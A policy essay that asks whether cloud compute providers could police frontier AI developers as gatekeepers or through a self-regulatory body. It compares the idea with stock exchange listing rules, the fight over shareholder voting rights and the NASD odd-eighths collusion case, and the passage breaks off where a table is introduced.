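# Cloud and compute providers as self-regulatory gatekeepers for frontier AI

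## What a private gatekeeper is and how to judge one

In law and regulation, a gatekeeper is a private party that can prevent misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. For example, an auditor can refuse to sign a company's accounts, and a stock exchange can refuse to list its shares. Developers of the most capable AI models need very large amounts of computing hardware and rent much of it from a few cloud companies. These companies could in principle write safety conditions into their contracts and refuse service to any developer that broke them.

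In European competition law, a "gatekeeper" is instead a large digital platform that regulators designate in order to restrain its own behaviour. According to National Law Review, the original proposal for that law also covered cloud services, so one company could be a gatekeeper in both senses.

### Compute, and what it means to rent it

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its output fits the training data, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any developer had used by early 2024. A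 single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second, without pause, would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total. Developers therefore split the work among tens of thousands of chips, which exchange results over fast connections.

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, keep buying more because a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as its training compute grows, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Heim and colleagues also explain that compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical goods made by few companies, and an owner can count them and take them away from a particular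 user, whereas anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model.

A compute provider rents out computing capacity. It may be a large general cloud company (a hyperscaler) or a smaller one that specialises in renting out AI chips (a neocloud). The provider supplies the chips, power and network, and the developer reserves capacity, connects remotely and runs its own software. By mid-2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had signed with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for chips in its Colossus data centres, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

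After Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic is committed to those bills while its own customers can leave at any time. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists a ten-year term with Amazon but also describes an agreement that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Providers depend on Anthropic too, because one that cuts off a customer of this size loses the income.

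### Kraakman's account of gatekeepers

The legal theory of gatekeepers goes back to Reinier Kraakman, a scholar of corporate law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold someone liable for a wrong that another person committed. The state's ordinary tool is a penalty on the wrongdoer. Sometimes that tool fails, for instance because the wrongdoer is hard to find or could never pay. Lawmakers can then turn to a third party whose cooperation the wrongdoer needs, and penalise that party for going along. Kraakman set four conditions for doing so, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In paraphrase:

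1. The misconduct is serious, and no workable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. Would-be gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can bring the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, such as the friction that policing adds to a gatekeeper's dealings with honest clients. Meeting the listed criteria is not quite enough. Gatekeeper liability supplements penalties on individuals and companies, and *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) treats it as justified only where the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives.

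The argument that direct penalties fail for frontier AI is strongest for catastrophes. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reasons that developers will give little weight to the threat of lawsuits, because a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for it. By the time a court ruled, the harm might be irreversible. The argument is much weaker for ordinary harms, because some developers have enough money to pay damages. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

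Kraakman's scheme also assumes there is a rule to break. An accountant who spots fraud knows it is illegal. But a developer that releases a powerful model after thin testing may have broken no law, so somebody has to decide what counts as misconduct before a provider can police it.

Gatekeepers differ in how much they must do. In Zittrain's summary, Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who turn away parties that fail a simple check; and chaperones, who watch and influence a client's behaviour through a long and close relationship. A bouncer needs little more than a list of names, but a chaperone needs expertise in the client's business. Lawyers and accountants have that expertise, while a company renting out chips may not. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that providers act together as securers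 of infrastructure, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

### Self-regulation, and where the comparison breaks down

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. In US securities markets, that agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has governed through SROs since 1934. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq are SROs, and so is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which governs more than 3,000 brokerage firms. As Thomas describes the model, the SEC can approve, change or reverse an SRO's rules. The SRO examines its members' conduct and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member that objects can appeal within the SRO, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

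Compute providers fit this pattern only in part. FINRA governs its own members. Companies accept an exchange's listing standards (the conditions for getting and keeping their shares traded there) in return for access to its market. A compute provider would govern its customers. Providers could regulate themselves as suppliers by agreeing whom they will serve and what they will check first, but the safety rules would bind a different industry.

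Thomas defends self-regulatory organisations (SROs) partly on the ground that the people who understand AI risk work inside the developers, where officials cannot easily hire them or see what they know. A cloud provider does not learn from running data centres whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Google is an exception because it also trains frontier models, but it therefore competes with some of the customers it would be judging. Consent is also a problem, because members of an SRO help write the rules that bind them, and developers would have no such role in a body made up only of their suppliers.

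Who pays whom also complicates the comparison. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, distinguishes two kinds of private enforcer. The older kind works for the firm it checks. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor, the auditor's main sanction was to withhold its signature, and Facebook could respond by taking its business elsewhere. The newer kind is a large company that controls access to a market, such as Facebook when it polices app developers on its platform. It is usually the client of the firms it polices, or at least a partner they cannot do without, and it can punish them severely by ending the relationship. A compute provider resembles both kinds. The developer pays it, as Facebook paid the auditor, but may be unable to replace the compute it provides.

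### Three possible arrangements

Compute providers could act as gatekeepers in three ways. The simplest is unilateral terms, where each provider writes safety conditions into its own contracts. For example, a cloud company might suspend any customer that trained a very large model without first testing whether it could help with biological weapons. The second is a provider self-regulator, an SRO that providers form to set common conditions under a supervising agency. It might require every member to refuse service to a developer that had concealed a serious safety incident. The third is certificate enforcement, where another body judges the developer's safety and the providers' only role is to refuse service to developers without its approval. A provider might, for example, give a developer access to a large cluster only after seeing a current certificate from an independent safety auditor.

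The arrangements require different amounts of judgement from the provider. In Kraakman's terms, certificate enforcement needs only a bouncer. Unilateral terms need something closer to a chaperone, because the provider has to decide what conduct is safe and then check whether the customer complies. A provider self-regulator could hire specialists for that work and share the cost, but competitors would then have to agree on whom to refuse. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on SROs for AI, identifies antitrust law as the main constraint on private governance.

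Thomas proposes an SRO of AI developers, with no role for compute providers. But such an SRO could issue the certificates that providers check. *Governing AI Without Agencies* lists membership, certification and market access as the means by which an SRO can impose sanctions, and refusing compute would be a strong way of restricting market access.

### Six tests

A provider's leverage is the damage it can do to a developer by refusing service, and without it developers can ignore the provider's conditions. Leverage depends partly on timing. A developer in the middle of a training run, or one serving paying users from rented chips, could lose a great deal at once, while a developer that has finished training can move the model files to other machines. Leverage also depends on the kind of model. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better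 than people can but took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Control over large clusters does little to prevent a dangerous model of that size, and better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute needed for any given level of capability. Heim and colleagues expect the control to last longest at the frontier, as long as extra compute still produces better models.

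Even a damaging refusal fails if the developer can go elsewhere. Coverage is the extent to which a gatekeeper, alone or with others, closes off the alternatives. It is the part of Kraakman's third condition that concerns the market. The securities system contains both extremes. A brokerage firm can register only with FINRA, whereas a company going public can choose among exchanges with different rules. In compute, the alternatives include another cloud company, a provider abroad, and the developer's own data centre. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and SpaceX show that one developer can have several suppliers at once.

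Visibility is the gatekeeper's ability to see a breach. Heim and colleagues report that data centre operators know little about a customer's work beyond details such as the number and type of chips, hours of use and internet traffic volume. Operators can use this information to help distinguish training a model from running one for users, but they cannot tell from it whether the developer tested the model properly, which is what most safety conditions would be about.

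A gatekeeper may also prefer not to know how its service is used. Zittrain recounts two US defamation cases. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a newsletter it carried because the court believed it had no reason to know the contents. In 1995 Prodigy, a similar service, fared worse because it had tried to screen what its users posted, and the court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive as a result. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling the following year, but the same incentive could return wherever a provider's liability grows with its knowledge.

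Independence concerns whether the gatekeeper profits from ignoring misconduct. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, which is much of the reason for enlisting them. Compute providers, however, earn more when their customers train more, whether or not those customers are careful. Some also own stakes in their customers. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's backers, along with the chip designer Nvidia. An investor might want a developer to be careful, since a disaster would destroy the value of its stake, but it also has reason to dislike a delay that lets a rival take the market.

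The backstop test concerns who must act when the gatekeeper does not. In securities, the SEC has its own enforcement powers, so it can act even if an SRO does not. A provider applying its own contract terms has nobody above it with a duty to intervene. It can waive a condition for a valuable customer, and outsiders may never find out. A gatekeeper may also be less likely to ignore violations if a government agency could step in.

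Fair process means that the refused party can contest the decision. Laidlaw criticises the older theory for treating the people gatekeepers control only as sources of misconduct, with little attention to their rights. Van Loo warns that a badly designed system of private enforcement would create a large area of unaccountable authority. A company with the power to cut off compute could use a safety clause against a competitor or an unpopular customer, or make a mistake. Heim and colleagues call for opportunities for judicial review where governments control compute, and a private refusal can do the same damage. Appeals also need to be quick, because a developer that wins after six months without chips may already have lost its customers.

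## Stock exchange listing rules

A stock exchange sets conditions for the companies that pay it to list their shares, as a compute provider would have to do for the developers that pay it for computing power. American exchanges have worked this way for about a century, so their history shows how they treat a valuable customer that breaks the rules.

### From application to delisting

A company applies to an exchange for a listing, and the exchange's staff check it against the listing standards. Some standards are numerical, such as a minimum number of shareholders or a minimum value of publicly held shares. Others concern how the company governs itself, for example whether a majority of its directors are independent of its managers. A successful applicant signs a listing agreement that binds it to the exchange's rules and to later changes in them. It also registers its shares with the SEC,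 which legally requires it to publish regular financial reports.

From then on the company has to keep its share price above a minimum, file its reports on time, hold annual meetings and keep enough independent directors. The part of the rulebook that covers breaches, Nasdaq's *Failure to Meet Listing Standards*, lays out the next steps in detail. Staff send the company a deficiency notice that identifies the rule and the facts. The company must announce the notice publicly within four business days, and Nasdaq halts trading in its shares if it does not. Most companies then get time to put the problem right:

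| Breach | Time Nasdaq allows |
|---|---|
| Share price below $1 for 30 business days in a row | 180 days, plus another 180 for some companies on its lowest tier |
| Late annual or quarterly report | 60 days to submit a plan; staff can allow up to 180 days from the due date, and a hearings panel up to 360 |
| One vacancy leaves the board without an independent majority | Until the next annual meeting or one year, whichever comes first, but at least 180 days |
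| Breach of the shareholder voting rule | 45 days to submit a plan, and up to 180 days from the notice to comply |
| Staff conclude that the listing raises a public interest concern | None |

If the company misses its deadline, staff issue a delisting determination. The company has seven days to request a hearing, which costs $20,000, and the request ordinarily keeps the shares trading until the panel decides. At least two people with no ties to Nasdaq sit on the panel. They aim to hear the case within 45 days, and the hearing usually lasts about an hour. They can grant an exception of up to 180 days from the determination. A company that loses can appeal to Nasdaq's Listing Council within 15 days for another $15,000, but its shares do not trade in the meantime unless the panel allows it. Nasdaq's board can also review the case. Finally, Nasdaq files a form with the SEC to delist the shares,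 and the company can still challenge the decision before the SEC and then in a federal appeals court. According to *Delisting in the United States*, the exchange's own rules matter more in delisting than the SEC's.

Nasdaq can respond to some governance breaches by publishing a letter of reprimand instead of delisting the company. Staff consider whether the breach was inadvertent, whether it materially harmed shareholders and whether the company has a pattern of violations.

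A compute provider could copy much of this procedure, including the written reasons and the outside panel, but the timing would be harder. A company with a low share price can wait a year without much danger to anyone, but a developer could finish training a model well within that time. In a few urgent cases, such as bankruptcy, Nasdaq suspends trading at once and holds the hearing afterwards. A provider would probably need to do the same for a serious safety breach.

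Listing staff also have an easier job than a provider would, because they can check share prices and filing dates in public records. Breaches of the governance rules are harder to see from outside, so exchanges depend heavily on companies to report their own. Most of what a provider would want to know about a developer's safety testing is similarly hard to learn without the developer's own reports.

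### What delisting costs

*Down and Out in the Stock Market* (Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio, 2008) reports that more than 9,000 companies had left US stock markets since 1995, almost half of them involuntarily. To measure the damage from delisting, the study followed companies that the NYSE delisted in 2002 as their shares moved to the Pink Sheets, a lightly regulated market for shares without an exchange listing.

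In a 2004 draft, Macey and colleagues report that when shares were delisted, their prices fell by about half and their volatility more than doubled. The spread, the gap between a dealer's selling and buying prices, tripled on average as a percentage of the share price. On the first day on the Pink Sheets the median spread was 25%, so an investor who bought a typical share and immediately sold it back would have lost more than a fifth of their money.

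Some of the fall in prices must have come from the companies' own troubles. The sample included Enron, Global Crossing and US Airways, which all went bankrupt and whose shares would have lost value wherever they traded. Trading conditions worsened for small companies, but the spread in dollars fell for large ones. Trading stayed heavy, averaging more than two million shares on the first day, so the NYSE gave up business by delisting these companies.

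Much of the loss from a delisting falls on shareholders, including those who had no part in the breach. The company keeps the money it has already raised but will find it harder to raise more. A compute provider that cut off a developer would similarly hurt the people and businesses using the developer's models, and might hesitate for that reason. The developer would suffer more directly than a delisted company does, because it needs compute every day to serve its customers.

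### One share, one vote

Shareholders elect a company's directors, so a founder whose shares carry extra votes can control the company while owning a small part of it. Bainbridge writes in *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19c-4* that one vote per share was the American norm for over a century. The NYSE began to refuse non-voting common shares in 1926, after an investment bank sold such shares in the carmaker Dodge Brothers to the public and kept control. The exchange made an exception in 1956 for Ford, whose founding family held 40% of the votes through a special class of stock. Otherwise it largely kept to its policy until the 1980s.

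By then the NYSE had serious rivals. The American Stock Exchange had accepted some companies with unequal votes since the 1970s. Nasdaq, which belonged at the time to the brokers' self-regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had no voting rule, and successful companies increasingly stayed there instead of moving up to the NYSE. A new wave of hostile takeovers also gave managers another reason to want unequal votes, because a block of high-vote shares could stop a takeover.

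In 1984 General Motors announced that it would issue a second class of stock with half a vote per share, which broke the NYSE's rule against unequal votes. According to Judge Stephen Williams's appeals court opinion in *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Williams (1990), the exchange "balked at enforcement" and, two years later, asked the SEC for permission to relax the rule. Its proposal would have allowed unequal votes if a majority of the independent directors and a majority of the public shareholders agreed.

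According to Macey and colleagues, the NYSE relaxed a listing rule because General Motors and the publisher Dow Jones threatened to move to Nasdaq. Companies almost never made that move. The study names only one that had done so by early 2004, the electronics company Aeroflex, in 2000. But the threat was enough, because losing General Motors would have hurt the NYSE far more than relaxing the rule.

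Instead of approving the NYSE's request, the SEC urged the exchanges to agree on a common standard. When they failed, it imposed one, Rule 19c-4, on 7 July 1988. The rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Governing certain listing or authorization determinations by national securities exchanges and associations*, barred exchanges from listing a US company that issued stock or took any other corporate action "with the effect of nullifying, restricting or disparately reducing" the votes of existing shareholders. This was already softer than the NYSE's old policy, because it let a new company sell shares with weak voting rights from the start.

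The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued, and on 12 June 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the SEC's rule on shareholder voting rights. The court held that the SEC had exceeded its authority and that voting rights were a matter for the states. *Court Allows Unequal Voting Rights on Stock* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that the court did not decide whether equal voting was a good idea. The SEC could change an exchange's rules only to further the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs US exchanges. The SEC argued that the Act's section on shareholder votes gave it that power. The court read the section as covering what companies tell shareholders and how they collect votes, and found nothing in it about how many votes each share carries. The SEC's reading would have let the agency write a national corporate law and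 enforce it by controlling access to the stock market.

Arthur Levitt, who became SEC chairman in 1993, pressed the exchanges to agree on a common standard. In 1994 the NYSE, the American Stock Exchange and the NASD adopted one close to Rule 19c-4, and that standard remains in force. The SEC could not have imposed it, but could approve it because the exchanges had proposed it.

The episode is a warning for any compute provider that plans to set strict terms alone. The NYSE had the most prestigious market in the country, yet it stopped enforcing a nearly sixty-year-old rule against one large customer that could list elsewhere. The exchanges then took ten years, under constant pressure from the SEC, to agree on a rule that was weaker than the NYSE's original.

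It is less clear that this hurt investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Shares in companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The first group may have been better companies, whose founders could demand better terms. But investors who dislike weak votes can pay less for the shares, so founders bear some of the cost of keeping control. If competition weakens the safety terms between a developer and a compute provider, the people at risk from an unsafe model get no similar compensation.

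### The rule that governs Anthropic's shares

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The 1994 standard, now Nasdaq Rule 5640, therefore applies to the company.

Anthropic's October filing, as Lichtenberg describes it, sets up five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions and gives no right to profits. Issuing more Class A shares cannot reduce that percentage. A trust holds another single share and uses it to elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's compute, hold Class N shares, which have no votes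 except where the law requires them.

Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the founders vote their share by majority, so any four of the seven can control it. If they cannot form a majority, their share is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

The NYSE's old policy would have prohibited this structure. Rule 5640 permits it because the founders' share was in place before the public bought any stock, so no public shareholder lost a vote. The rule would become relevant if Anthropic later tried to reduce the voting power of the Class A shares, for instance by issuing insiders a new class with ten votes per share. Founder control has also become common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared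 with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

A stricter rule might not have made Anthropic safer. Wise quotes the company telling investors that it considers its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founders with a secure majority can give up profit for the sake of caution, but if they abandoned caution instead, public shareholders could not vote them out.

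Nasdaq's voting rule had allowed such structures for three decades, so the exchange did not have to loosen it to win this listing. Recent competition for very large technology companies has also involved share indexes. Funds that track an index must buy the shares in it, so early entry guarantees demand for a newly listed company's shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that investors would see new index inclusion rules in action once SpaceX was public. SpaceX raised $75 billion that month. Losing a listing of that size would hurt an exchange much as losing General Motors would have hurt the NYSE.

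### How consistently exchanges delist

Exchanges do remove companies, often against the companies' will. But Macey and colleagues found that how long this took varied considerably, and that some companies kept trading for months after failing the requirements (or even years, according to an earlier draft of their paper). Both the NYSE and Nasdaq had given themselves wide discretion in their rules. The NYSE could judge any company's suitability individually, whether or not it met the numerical standards. In February 1961 it used this kind of discretion to delist five Cuban railway and sugar companies after Fidel Castro's government had seized their assets.

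The draft also found that exchanges delisted few companies for misconduct, even in the years of the Enron scandal, and suggested that competition for listings was partly responsible. Later experience with governance rules fits that explanation. Exchanges tend to give companies in breach more time and rarely delist them, although delisting is their only serious penalty. This leniency can be reasonable, because a company that appoints a missing director within its deadline has complied with the rule. But outsiders can't tell whether an exchange is being patient or showing favouritism, and the exchange earns fees from the companies it gives more time.

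Nasdaq has recently cut back its discretion for very small companies. Under a new rule, a company whose listed shares are worth less than $5 million for 30 business days in a row faces immediate suspension with no period to recover, and asking for a hearing does not keep its shares trading. The SEC approved the rule and then put it on hold pending a petition for review, according to Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Approves A Hard $5 Million Market Value Floor For Continued Listing* (2026). Gunderson Dettmer's *Nasdaq Expands Discretion to Deny Initial Listings for Third-Party Manipulation Risks* reports that some new companies now also need at least $15 million of freely tradable shares in public hands to list, up from $5 million or $8 million.

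These rules protect investors from shares that are easy to manipulate, and they cost Nasdaq little because tiny companies bring in little money. A compute provider, by contrast, would have to enforce its conditions against a few frontier developers that are among its largest customers. The General Motors case is therefore a better guide to how enforcement might go than the removal of small companies.

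### Government use of exchanges as enforcers

Exchanges have been firmer where Congress decided what they had to enforce. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 directed the SEC to make every exchange refuse to list companies without an independent audit committee. The SEC did so in April 2003 with Rule 10A-3. The committee's members are directors who may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee, not the company's managers, hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and it must have a procedure for handling complaints about the accounts. Most listed US companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004.

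A company could not avoid the rule by changing exchanges, because all of them had to adopt it. Exchanges also have less room to be lenient. Nasdaq cannot issue a reprimand in place of delisting when a company breaks a standard that Rule 10A-3 requires. It can still allow time to comply if a committee member stops being independent for reasons outside that person's control. The company then has until its next annual meeting or one year after the change, whichever comes first. Rule 10A-3 regulates a company's internal affairs much as the SEC's voting rule had, but this time Congress had directly ordered the SEC to act.

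The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, used access to US stock markets to put pressure on the Chinese government. Sarbanes-Oxley had created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the US, and China had refused to give the board's inspectors full access to audit firms in China. Under the new Act, if the board could not inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the company's shares on every US exchange and in off-exchange markets such as the Pink Sheets.

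In December 2021 the board determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and in March 2022 the SEC began naming the affected companies. China signed an agreement on access that August. The board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two large audit firms, and on 15 December 2022 the board announced that it had gained complete access for the first time. It withdrew its 2021 determination before any company had reached the three-year limit. Two weeks later Congress shortened the limit to two years, which kept up the pressure. In its first inspection reports, published in May 2023, the board identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits examined.

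The threat of delisting worked without anyone carrying it out, but it did not keep every company on US exchanges. Five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced in August 2022 that they would leave the NYSE. Others, such as Alibaba, could have relied on their Hong Kong listings. But the US market was still valuable enough to most of the Chinese companies listed there that China preferred to let the inspectors in.

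This arrangement is close to certificate enforcement. The oversight board judged whether it could inspect the auditors, the SEC listed the companies affected, and the exchanges would only have had to stop trading in those companies' shares. No exchange had to decide whether a Chinese audit was sound or risk losing a customer to a more lenient rival. A government that wanted compute providers to refuse uncertified developers could divide the work in the same way, although developers might have alternatives abroad, as Alibaba did.

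### The limit on subject matter

Nasdaq tested how far an exchange can go without Congress when it proposed a board diversity rule, which the SEC approved on 6 August 2021. Most Nasdaq-listed companies had to publish figures on the make-up of their boards, and either have at least two diverse directors or explain why they did not. Generally, one director had to be a woman and the other had to be LGBTQ+ or from an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority. Any explanation satisfied the rule, but a company that neither met the target nor explained why risked being delisted.

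Two advocacy groups challenged the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rule. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld the approval in October 2023, but the full court reheard the case and overturned it by nine votes to eight on 11 December 2024. The Exchange Act bars exchanges from using their powers under it to regulate matters unrelated to its purposes. The majority took those purposes to be mainly preventing fraud, manipulation and anticompetitive conduct by exchanges, and found that the race, sex or sexuality of directors was not sufficiently related to them. Nasdaq and the SEC had argued that investors wanted the information, but the majority replied that disclosure was one of the Act's methods, not a purpose in itself. The dissenting judges thought the SEC had only a limited role in reviewing a rule that a private exchange had chosen for its own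 market. Nasdaq did not appeal.

An exchange that tried to add AI safety to its listing standards would run into the same provision. A disclosure rule would be its best option, because a developer that causes a disaster will probably ruin its shareholders too. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's filing already warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A rule that required developers to test their models to protect the public would be much harder to connect to fraud or manipulation. An SRO of compute providers would have a similar problem unless Congress wrote AI safety into the statute that created it. A provider that put safety terms into its own contracts would not need such a statute, because it would not be using statutory powers.

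## The NASD, the Nasdaq dealers and the NYSE specialists

Until 1996 the NASD, the brokers' self-regulator, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the firms that traded on it. Those firms controlled the NASD's board and most of its committees. When evidence emerged that many of the firms were discouraging one another from offering investors better prices, the NASD did not investigate. Compute providers that formed a self-regulator would have a similar conflict of interest.

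### An association run by its members

The NASD, the dealers' regulator, began overseeing share trading outside the exchanges in 1939 and opened Nasdaq in 1971. By 1996 Nasdaq was the second largest stock market in the United States, with nearly 6,000 issues worth more than $1 trillion. Its investors generally traded with a dealer, called a market maker, rather than directly with each other. Each dealer posted a bid, the price at which it would buy, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. The average stock had eleven dealers. Small investors usually sold at the highest bid from any dealer and bought at the lowest ask, so the gap between those prices, called the inside spread, was a cost to them and a source of profit for dealers.

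The SEC's August 1996 report describes how the NASD governed itself. Its by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board. District committees of members decided which disciplinary cases to bring, heard those cases and ruled on firms' applications to join. A Trading Committee made up largely of market makers proposed the rules for trading on Nasdaq. In 1995 a review panel appointed by the NASD and led by former senator Warren Rudman called this committee "quite literally, a traders' committee".

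Congress and the SEC had placed fewer restrictions on Nasdaq dealers than on traders at the exchanges because they expected competition among many dealers to keep prices fair. An SEC study had warned in 1963 that competition in this market might be partly illusory.

### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers quoted most Nasdaq stocks above $10 in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). Christie and Schultz examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). Dealers almost never used the odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8) for 70 of them, including Apple and the software company Lotus.

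Eisenbeiss (2002), in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*, reproduces more of the 1991 data. Christie and Schultz compared the Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks of similar price and size on the NYSE and the American Stock Exchange. Odd eighths made up more than 40% of the quotes on the exchanges and less than 16% on Nasdaq. Odd-eighth quotes in the 70 stocks lasted less than two minutes on average, while even-eighth quotes lasted 20 to 35 minutes.

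A simple example, adapted from one in the SEC's report, shows what investors lost. Three dealers quote the same stock:

| Dealer | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20.00 | $20.75 |
| B | $20.25 | $21.00 |
| C | $20.50 | $21.25 |

The best bid is C's $20.50 and the best ask is A's $20.75, so the inside spread is 25 cents. Suppose C is willing to pay $20.625 (20 5/8). If C posts that bid, the inside spread halves to 12.5 cents, and an investor selling 1,000 shares receives $20,625. If C avoids odd eighths, the investor receives $20,500, and someone who buys 1,000 shares and resells them at unchanged quotes loses $250 instead of $125.

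An understanding that each dealer would keep a wide gap between its own bid and ask prices would not have been enough to keep the inside spread wide. In an example from *Collusion Hypothesis*, two dealers each keep their bid and ask 25 cents apart, but one dealer's quotes are an eighth higher than the other's, so the inside spread is only 12.5 cents. If both use only even eighths, the inside spread cannot fall below 25 cents unless it is zero.

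Christie and Schultz found that trading volume, volatility and other ordinary influences on spreads could not explain the pattern. They inferred tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high through a shared understanding without an explicit agreement, but had no direct proof. In *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (Los Angeles Times, 1994), the NASD's chief operating officer, Richard Ketchum, did not dispute that the stocks rarely traded at narrower spreads, but said there were legitimate reasons and called the study "slanderous".

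That article appeared on 26 May 1994. The next day dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths heavily, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple followed one trading day later. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft had changed together. The publicity may not have been the only cause, because on 24 May an NASD executive had urged dealers at a meeting at the investment bank Bear Stearns to narrow their spreads. Either way, the dealers could offer better prices in these stocks as soon as they came under pressure.

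### What the SEC found

The SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn. Its staff listened to thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines and took testimony from dealers and NASD officials. They found a widely followed convention that dealers who kept their own bid and ask in a stock at least 75 cents apart were supposed to quote it only in even eighths. Before May 1994, more than 80% of the domestic stocks on Nasdaq's main list fitted the convention.

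Traders called this convention an "ethic" or a "tradition", and some enforced it. A dealer that narrowed the spread could expect calls complaining about it, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with it. One trader recalled giving in to such calls as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted". On Instinet, a private trading system where quotes were anonymous and did not affect the prices dealers owed the public, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks.

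The NASD had known of the practice since at least 1990. In June of that year its Trading Committee discussed the "ethic" and the telephone calls, with NASD staff present, and decided that a dealers' trade association should handle the matter. In June 1992 a senior executive sent management a memorandum that described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price. The NASD still did not investigate. It worried about wide spreads mainly because the NYSE was using them to win listings from Nasdaq. After the 1994 study appeared, the NASD commissioned research to discredit it. Its contract with one outside economist allowed it to block publication for $1,000.

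Meanwhile the NASD was strict with firms that the market makers disliked. Some smaller brokers relied heavily on the Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled customers' orders at the dealers' posted prices. Market makers complained that these brokers were exploiting them. The NASD responded with special inspections, a telephone number for reporting violations, and slow reviews of membership applications from similar firms. But when a market maker refused to honour its posted price, the investor or broker had to complain in writing and might wait months. Even a successful complaint did not get them the trade. After one disciplinary case in 1992, an NASD executive congratulated the staff on their service to "our market maker customers".

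An SRO of compute providers could go wrong in the same way. Its largest members might insist on strict checks of a small neocloud that undercut their prices, but be lenient about a violation by a developer they had invested in. Each decision might look reasonable, and the bias would show only in the overall pattern. Two professors were able to find a pattern on Nasdaq because researchers had access to data on quotes. Records of what developers do with rented chips are confidential, so outsiders could check a provider SRO's work like this only if the SRO published data on its cases.

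The SEC also accepted some responsibility, since it was supposed to be supervising the NASD. Four years passed between the Trading Committee's discussion and the SEC's inquiry, which followed an academic study, lawsuits and newspaper reports. But pressure from the SEC had an effect once it came. The report counts the NASD's formal disciplinary actions against firms that also belonged to the NYSE, a group that included the largest in the industry:

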